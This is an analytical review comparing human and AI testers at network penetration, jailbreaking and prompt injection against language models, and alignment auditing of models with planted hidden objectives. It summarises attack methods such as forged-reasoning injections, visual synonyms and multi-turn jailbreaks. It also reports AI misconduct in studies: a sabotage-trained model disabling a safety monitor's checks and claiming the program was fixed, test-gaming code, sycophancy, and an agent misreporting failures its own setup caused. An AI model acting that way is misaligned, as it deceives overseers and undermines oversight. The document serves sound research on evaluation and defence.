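The fact that the agent found every flaw at least once is weak evidence for this. The agent succeeded in eight of 20 attempts. If hints made no difference and every attempt had a 40% chance of success, the agent would find a given flaw at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), and all four flaws about 72% of the time. Comparing hint levels is more informative. The agent succeeded in seven of 12 attempts with high, medium or low hints, but in only one of eight with less help. Hints probably did help, although the estimate is very rough because the agent attempted each flaw only once at each level.

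Stronger hints did not always produce better results. The agent found the remote console with a medium hint and when it knew only which machine to test, but missed it with a high hint. (The paper's text lists the high hint as successful instead of the weakest one, which contradicts its table.) The agent found the profile-page flaw with high and low hints but not with a medium one. These reversals are most likely due to chance, which could equally explain some of the successes.

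The failures also seem to be of two kinds. With little help, the agent usually submitted flaws other than the target, as many as six in one attempt. Lin and colleagues think it moved on once it had found something on the machine. That fits a failure of recognition or a habit of stopping too soon. But in all three failures with high or medium hints, the agent ran out of time without submitting anything. An agent that has a strong hint and still finds nothing in two hours may well lack the technique, or at least be slow. A strong hint can also supply part of the method, and then even a success would not show that the agent already had the technique.

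The mail server most clearly supports the researchers' interpretation. The agent found the flaw at all three stronger levels and missed it at both weaker ones. The professional who found it spotted it in ordinary scan results and tested it by typing text commands, so the agent had no obvious disadvantage in tools. The researchers rated the flaw's detection difficulty at only 2, meaning a vulnerability scanner can detect it, so the hard part was apparently recognizing that it was worth testing.

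Judging by the titles in the study's list of findings, most of the professionals also missed three of the four flaws that the agent missed. One professional, the second-highest scorer, found all four. Only one other person reported the profile page, and nobody else reported the mail server or the login page. For these three flaws, the experiment therefore compares the agent with one or two unusually successful people, not with the typical professional. Lin and colleagues also gave hints only to the agent. They did not give people hints about the flaws that only ARTEMIS had found, so the study cannot show whether people missed those flaws because they did not recognize them or because they lacked the technique.

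### A console and an old server

Eight of the ten people found the flaw in the remote console, and neither version of ARTEMIS found it without hints. This is weak evidence about expertise, although it looks like the study's best example of human superiority. The researchers gave the flaw the lowest possible difficulty rating because a visitor only had to open the page and use the console as its makers intended. ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with the graphical page. It searched online for known weaknesses in that version of the software, submitted some minor faults in the site's settings and moved on.

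The missing graphical interface can't be the whole explanation, since the agent found the flaw in two of its five later attempts. The agent missed the more serious flaw partly because it moved on quickly after finding a first one. The strongest human testers were more likely to keep exploring a machine at that point.

Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old Dell server-management device by connecting from the command line. The device's encryption was so outdated that current browsers could not load its web page, and the people who tried it gave up. Six of the ten people broke into or found a flaw in a newer model with a modern web page. Lin and colleagues report that no person found the flaw in the older model, although they also list two people with findings on an old generation of the device. The machines' addresses are masked, so readers cannot check whether these were different machines.

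The same limitation that kept ARTEMIS from seeing the console thus helped it with the old server, because it did not depend on a browser. The professionals presumably knew that a browser error does not mean a machine is secure, but in practice they stopped when they saw one. Neither case is much evidence of who has the better intuition.

The login page and the profile page are harder to classify. A tester can examine both through text, and the agent found both flaws that way when it had enough help. A graphical interface might have made the flaws easier to notice, but it wasn't necessary. Of the four misses, only the one involving the console can be attributed mainly to the interface.

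### Assuming instead of testing

A month later, *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) described bad habits in agents that had little to do with graphical pages. The team worked at a cyber-defence test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces and wanted to automate attack planning for training exercises, since two attack paths for one three-day exercise had taken up to 30 person-months of expert work. They first tried two existing agents, the specialised Cochise and the general coding agent OpenHands, on a practice network of 46 machines. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each ran three times, for two to five and a half hours each time.

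Both agents scanned the network well, but Cochise never broke in and OpenHands never got past the first machine. Cochise rejected one possible attack without trying it because the software's version number didn't match. It spent its time on minor leaks from a web server and left other machines unexamined. OpenHands broke in on all three runs, but its connection failed eight times in total. After each failure, it repeated the original attack and continued exploring without first setting up a more stable connection. It also searched only one part of the internal network.

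Tung and colleagues contrasted the agents with skilled human testers. When unsure whether an attack would work, the agents assumed it would fail, whereas skilled people usually test it. People also explore broadly before committing to an approach and prepare for foreseeable problems, but the agents narrowed their search early and reacted after something had gone wrong. The agents kept track of long tasks well enough, so the researchers attributed these differences to poor judgement rather than the memory loss that had hampered earlier systems.

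These contrasts are plausible, but no people attacked the network for comparison. The researchers looked at where each agent had failed and used their own experience to judge what a skilled tester would typically have done. If they thought a person would have succeeded, they blamed the agent's choices. This method is more likely to reveal human advantages than human mistakes. The professionals who gave up on the old Dell device also made assumptions instead of testing them, and one of them would have looked bad in a similar analysis.

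Fairly simple changes to the scaffold also reduce some of the bad habits. AEGIS, a system that Tung and colleagues built later, has full access to the network and tries each candidate attack in isolation before including it in a plan. To prove that an attack worked, its agent must create a file on the target, and a separate program checks that the file exists. After repeated failures, a second language model looks for faulty assumptions. These steps make the agent test what it would otherwise assume, but they depend on access that an outside attacker would not have.

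### People with AI against people without it

In August 2026, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, published a comparison of human-only teams and teams that used AI. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the data come from a capture-the-flag competition in November 2025, in which both groups faced the same 36 challenges. One human team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Across the whole field, however, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast.

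The smaller gap at the top fits the idea that AI mostly supplies skills the best hackers already have, but it does not show that agents lack a particular kind of noticing. The AI-assisted teams included people, so their four unsolved challenges were failures of people and AI together. One team's perfect score is also a single result, and another team might finish first if the contest were repeated.

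In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. The company does not credit AI with the improvement, because the challenges and the competitors had also changed.

### Old flaws in well-examined code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* repeats the detail that automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem.

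These discoveries are hard to reconcile with a general claim that agents overlook what people find. The OpenBSD flaw, which people had missed for 27 years, arose from an incomplete check and an arithmetic error. Either could seem harmless on its own, like the weak signs that an experienced nurse connects.

The discoveries do not show that the model had an intuition for where to look. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that finding the OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, or at most about $20 a run, and that the same search produced dozens of other findings. If each run had only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, 1,000 runs would still find it 63% of the time. Repetition can therefore partly substitute for intuition. Each new run also starts without the previous run's assumptions, unlike a human expert rereading the same code. This may be an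 advantage, since people who arrived late at industrial emergencies often diagnosed them correctly.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI notes one of their points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several security tests and caused no catastrophe after its release. This argument concerns how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals and how much harm would follow. If other models have similar abilities, the case against a lasting human advantage is stronger.

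### The UK AI Security Institute's networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders, and their vulnerabilities formed a chain in which each successful step led to the next. On one of them, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. The Decoder reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

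A planted chain mainly tests whether a model recognises deliberately placed flaws. AISI's next major test, a network called Zero Energy, had no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of its twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem.

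AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate domains for offices, management systems and research. The models started on an attacking machine that was connected to the network, but they had no login. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

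The models' methods are more relevant to human expertise than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. The reverse engineers in Votipka and colleagues' study worked similarly. Eleven months before AISI's tests, Tung and colleagues had complained of almost the opposite behaviour.

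The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One set of Windows defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine.

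AISI rightly counts the router mistake against the result, because it gave the models a better starting position than intended. But a model that exploited the mistake also gave some evidence that it could notice flaws without being told about them, since nobody had planted the mistake and the people who built the network had missed it.

Zero Energy is less informative about choosing where to search. It was a small, tidy network without real users or forgotten old equipment, whereas the university's network of 8,000 machines had plenty of both. The test also had a single objective, so it could not measure what the models overlooked. A model could have missed ten serious flaws that did not lead towards the research domain and still have got a perfect score. No people attacked the same network, so there is no human score for comparison.

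Real software remains harder for these models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model searched for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the three lower categories. The newer model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the designers' difficulty ratings did not quite match its results.

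## Humans and agents attacking the same AI models

Only ten professionals tested the university network, and no people attacked Zero Energy for comparison. AI models are easier to test with large numbers of people, because anyone with a web browser can attack one. Between August 2024 and July 2026, researchers published four comparisons of human and automated attacks on models. People did better in two and automation in the other two, but each study counted successes differently.

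### Conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, found that humans had a large advantage over automated attacks. They tested four defences meant to stop language models from answering harmful requests. Each defence was a modified version of Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The human testers were experienced, and nearly all had red-teamed at least three leading models before those models were released.

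For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had up to 30 minutes to get an answer from the model through conversation. If that person only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected the result, someone else could start over, with at most three people per request. On the three defences that the researchers could also attack automatically, people succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the requests. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%, even though a request counted as a success if any of the six worked. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth, closed defence. Its developers had reported that automated attacks never worked on it, but they had tested it under different conditions.

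The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could lead up to the harmful request over several. Li and colleagues left out an automated attack that also works through conversation, because its code was not yet available. The study therefore can't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation, and the researchers urge caution in comparing the human and automated results.

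A smaller experiment, on a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge, suggests that the testers' skill had limits. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. After a total of 240 hours, the testers had recovered answers to 22 of 43 questions, compared with 11 for the six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need to know a technical subject to do better.

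Automated attackers soon improved. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), citing Kritz and colleagues, reports that the most capable language models had become about as good at attacking as experienced human red-teamers.

### People who wrote scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts from Crucible, a free practice site run by the company Dreadnode. Over 400 days, 1,674 people attacked 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret that its instructions tell it to keep. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved about 49% of the challenges they tried.

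Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand. Both rates are for human users, since the automation consisted of scripts that they ran. In 187 of the 347 cases with automation, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand.

Some of the gap probably reflects persistence, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight. The researchers had to infer who was using a script, and they began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five messages would therefore usually count as a failed manual session. People who can write scripts may also be better attackers to begin with. But users tended to automate the harder challenges, which by itself would lower automation's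 success rate.

Persistence can still be an advantage. In one challenge, a script succeeded on its 614th attempt, and a person typing by hand would probably have stopped long before that. Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for scripted ones, but people have little reason to write a script for a problem they can solve in two minutes.

### A crowd against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, used an automated attacker that could adapt to its target. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They also compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios, in which an AI assistant carried out an ordinary task such as handling messages or travel bookings. The scenarios paired various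 defences with models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

The automated attacker was an evolutionary search that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. It ran once on each scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants, although usually fewer than 500 attempted any one scenario.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%). Nasr and colleagues concluded that human red-teaming was still valuable and automated methods could not yet find every weakness.

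The results for individuals were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

### GPT-Red and the human competitors

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger gap in the other direction. GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained against a collection of defenders, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals.

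The human attacks came from a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Competitors saw the conversation up to the point where they could insert text, and they knew exactly which harmful action the model had to take. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's final reply to the user also gave no sign of it.

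According to OpenAI's technical paper, the researchers started with scenarios that already contained human-written attacks, removed those attacks and had a model write replacements. They compared average attack success rates, which suggests that the 13% is the share of human-written attacks that worked, not the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded.

The competition's data support this reading. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark with up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, including 109 that had worked on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so the human competitors as a group must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the two main rounds' 37 scenarios, or 35%. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second round.

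The 13% is also higher than the success rate per attempt for any model in the competition, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. So OpenAI presumably compared GPT-Red with a selection of the stronger human attacks, which is less unfair than comparing it with every attempt by every beginner.

GPT-Red could also test drafts on the target before choosing its final attack. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attacks when it couldn't test its drafts. It did much better when it could, and GPT-Red did better still. The human competitors could also test drafts, and made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging. But GPT-Red's testing tool can return more information, including a full record of the target's actions and the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

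### Was the new attack new?

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the target's own reasoning. The target may then treat an outsider's instruction as its own conclusion. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 at rates above 95%. In the technical paper, OpenAI says that GPT-Red discovered the attack independently and that another research group found the same kind of attack at about the same time.

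However, people in the 2025 competition were already forging a model's reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and found forged reasoning in 13,878 of them. It succeeded in 4.3% of those attempts, the highest rate of any strategy. OpenAI describes its discovery as a direct injection, which the user sends to the model, whereas the competitors hid theirs in material that the model read. The agent may well have reached the idea on its own and made much better use of it, but human testers were able to find it too.

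### Combining people or averaging them

The table shows how differently the four studies set up the contest.

| Study | Human side | Automated side | Unit of success | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three experienced testers per request, 30 minutes each | Six single-message attacks, combined | One harmful request | 52–88% | 8–68% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users running scripts, some also working by hand | One user's work on one challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% |
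| Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 competitors, combined | One run of a search, up to 800 queries | One scenario | 100% | 69% |
| OpenAI | Attacks from a competition with 464 people, apparently averaged | GPT-Red, with a tool for testing drafts | One scenario | 13% | 84% |

The last two rows look contradictory mainly because one study combined people's successes and the other seems to have averaged them. Suppose each of 400 people independently has a 1% chance of breaking a scenario. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. A study that combined their successes would report that figure, while one that averaged them would report 1%. With 29 such scenarios, the group would have a 59% chance of breaking all of them, although a typical member would break none.

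Adding people helps real crowds less than this, because people tend to fail on the same scenarios. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. They broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, but would have broken about 30 if they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had had the same independent chance of success.

Even so, attacks can succeed against nearly every agent despite a low success rate per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Only about 3% succeeded, but a benchmark that the organisers built from these attacks broke nearly every agent and policy they tested.

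A company that releases a model to the public should look at the combined figure, because a crowd will have access to the model and any one of them might break it. A company deciding whether to hire a tester or run an agent needs to know how well one tester does. The combined figure is also weak evidence of expertise, since a crowd of lucky beginners could produce it.

### Other reasons for the disagreement

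The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* ran only once, so it did not have the crowd's advantage. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³). Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to help, because results varied a lot between runs, but they would not help if the search could never succeed in the nine scenarios it failed. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it would probably help more than running it for longer.

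Competitors' effort also depended on the prizes. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and up to $8,000 for the best overall score, which also rewarded short attacks. A competitor with a working attack therefore had a reason to keep shortening it instead of moving on to an unsolved scenario. In the Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. An average over all the attempts would mostly describe those 50, who may not have been the most skilled. None of the competitions shows what an expert could do when paid to work equally hard on every scenario.

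The targets and the automated attackers changed as well. On a wider set of 80 scenarios with no added defence, the search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro every time but GPT-5 Mini only 75% of the time. If the 29 shared scenarios had included only weaker models, the search might have matched the crowd. GPT-Red had an advantage over its target, because OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and ran it against the older GPT-5.1. The 2024 study used attack programs on their default settings, without adjusting them for the defences they faced.

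### How far the gap has closed

Automated attackers are probably now better than most individual human testers at prompt injection when someone else sets the goal. In 2025, a single run of an automated search did better than two of the three people who attempted every scenario. GPT-Red's lead the following year was too large to be explained by how results were counted, although averaging probably makes it look larger than its lead over the best human testers would be.

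GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: it cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. No people attempted the same task for comparison.

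The evidence is weaker for other kinds of attack. OpenAI says it has trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks, attacks using images and attacks over several turns. OpenAI's comparison with people also did not include jailbreaking through conversation, the task on which people did so well in 2024.

The four studies also provide little evidence about the skill of knowing where to look. Li and colleagues chose the harmful requests, and Dreadnode set the challenges. In the two prompt-injection comparisons, the organisers chose both the harmful action and the place where the attacker could insert text. Attackers still had to notice promising responses and decide when to change approach, but they did not have to decide which part of a system to examine or what would count as a flaw. OpenAI says in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not explored.

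Even for fixed goals, nobody has yet compared the best people with the best agents on equal terms. Such a comparison would need to give both sides the same targets, information and number of attempts at each scenario. It would also need to report results for individual people and single agent runs alongside each side's combined results. Gray Swan's competition could host such a comparison. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. It has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections against agents in commercial use.

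Such a test should also record which scenarios each side broke. In the 2025 comparison, people found attacks for all nine scenarios where the automated search failed. OpenAI's headline figures do not show whether people succeeded in any of the 16% of scenarios where GPT-Red failed. If they did, human testers would still add coverage, even with a much lower average success rate.

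## Flaws that no one told the tester to look for

In the contests where people and agents competed to attack AI models, the organisers decided beforehand what counted as a successful attack. Outside such contests, a tester may come across behaviour that nobody has yet classified as a failure. Recognising it as one takes judgement about what matters and to whom, as well as the ingenuity needed to find a new route to a known failure.

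Ahmad and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI where testers found a new way to cause a harm that the company already wanted to prevent. OpenAI had built defences to stop its image generator, DALL-E, from producing sexually explicit pictures, and testers got past them with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones.

Ahmad and colleagues classify GPT-4o's unintentional imitation of users' voices as a novel risk. The model's words could be correct even when the voice was wrong, so a grader that read only a transcript would have missed the problem. Once a tester has described it, a program can compare the model's voice with the user's and measure how often the imitation happens. Ahmad and colleagues think outside testers are most useful before that point, when nobody has enough experience with a new system to know what a good automated test would measure.

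The harm a copied voice can do depends on who hears it. It might startle the user, but it could deceive a relative or a bank that identifies customers by voice. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers start from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" After a round of testing, someone must decide whether a finding violates an existing policy or calls for a new one, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes as a key step. A judge model can apply a policy only after the developer has written it.

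### The update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

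Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Employees who know the intended behaviour well also talk to each new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and chose to launch it.

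The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

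The A/B test was a particularly poor check for this flaw. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing. The employees' impressions were valuable because the employees were comparing the model with a standard of good behaviour, not just saying whether they liked it.

Those impressions look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Nobody had asked the testers to check for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They had noticed that something was off but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, couldn't explain it. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine.

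That second number matters a lot. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about eight flawed ones and 27 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 23% chance of having a serious flaw. That would justify a few more days of investigation, but probably not cancelling the release.

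Sycophancy was also a known risk. OpenAI had been discussing it for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats as a sign that the update came out too early. An automated agent told to look for sycophancy might well have found it. The case is therefore better evidence for listening to testers' doubts than for the idea that only people can find such flaws.

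OpenAI had also misjudged how much the flaw mattered. It says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Excessive praise does little harm when a user shares a poem but could be dangerous when the user plans to stop taking medication. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

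### Searching for a hidden objective

It is hard to measure how many flaws testers miss in a real model, because nobody has a complete list. Researchers can get round this by planting a flaw and asking others to find it, which is called an auditing game. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

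People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent given the same challenge found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

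People did better than the agent on these figures, but four teams is a very small sample, and a team is not equivalent to a single run of an agent. The pooled result is also lower than one might expect. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would find the objective 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and more runs would do much better. Either the runs tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling lost some correct answers. On the other hand, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

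Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One built tests for behaviours that a researcher described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to search for any concerning behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

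### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues created a much larger one. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a Llama model, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

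An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of them correct.

| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus three other ways of prompting the target | 34.5–35.0% |
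| The same three, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model conducts long test conversations with another, each based on a short written instruction called a seed. Petri's summaries helped agents identify some behaviours but made others harder to identify. Agents with the summaries identified a habit of deferring to users, even when users are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model only about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas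 taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The honesty tool did harm in a different way. It often made the target admit to faults it did not have, and the agents then followed these false leads.

Some agents missed the behaviour even when they had evidence of it. One model became steadily more peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar fault. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool pointed towards programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

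Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one from many possibilities is hard. The trainee nurse who missed the baby's sepsis had a similar problem. The study did not have people search the same models, so it cannot show that people would have done better.

The success rate also depends heavily on the target. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The agents also knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses, advantages that a real auditor lacks.

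Training can improve an agent's audits, but a poorly designed reward makes them worse. The first two rewards in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and gave the auditor targets without any planted behaviour for half of its training. Haiku 4.5 trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and almost never raised a false alarm. It had stopped pressing targets to confess, and instead varied one feature of a scenario at a time and compared the replies.

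### When the evidence gets lost

An auditor can also collect the right evidence and then fail to report it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's internal form of Petri on all five, using about 700 seeds. Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's new models in the same way before release, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

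Bowman identified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage. In one conversation, a model was asked to repair a program that watches for dangerous AI behaviour. The model disabled the program's checks and reported that the program was fixed.

Part of the problem is that averaging hides rare failures. If ten of 2,000 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 1, while the others score 0.1 for minor oddities, the average is 0.1045, barely different from the 0.1 of a model that never sabotages anything. Bowman instead read the conversations with the highest scores. Many of the most incriminating ones had scored highly for "bizarre" behaviour, a category that does not require the agent to interpret the behaviour.

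The problem was more in selecting evidence than in noticing it, and a better summary might largely fix it. The harmless versions also behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. And the test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

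More capable models still have trouble selecting what matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

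In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A red-teaming agent that made the same mistake could report a flaw that the model did not have.

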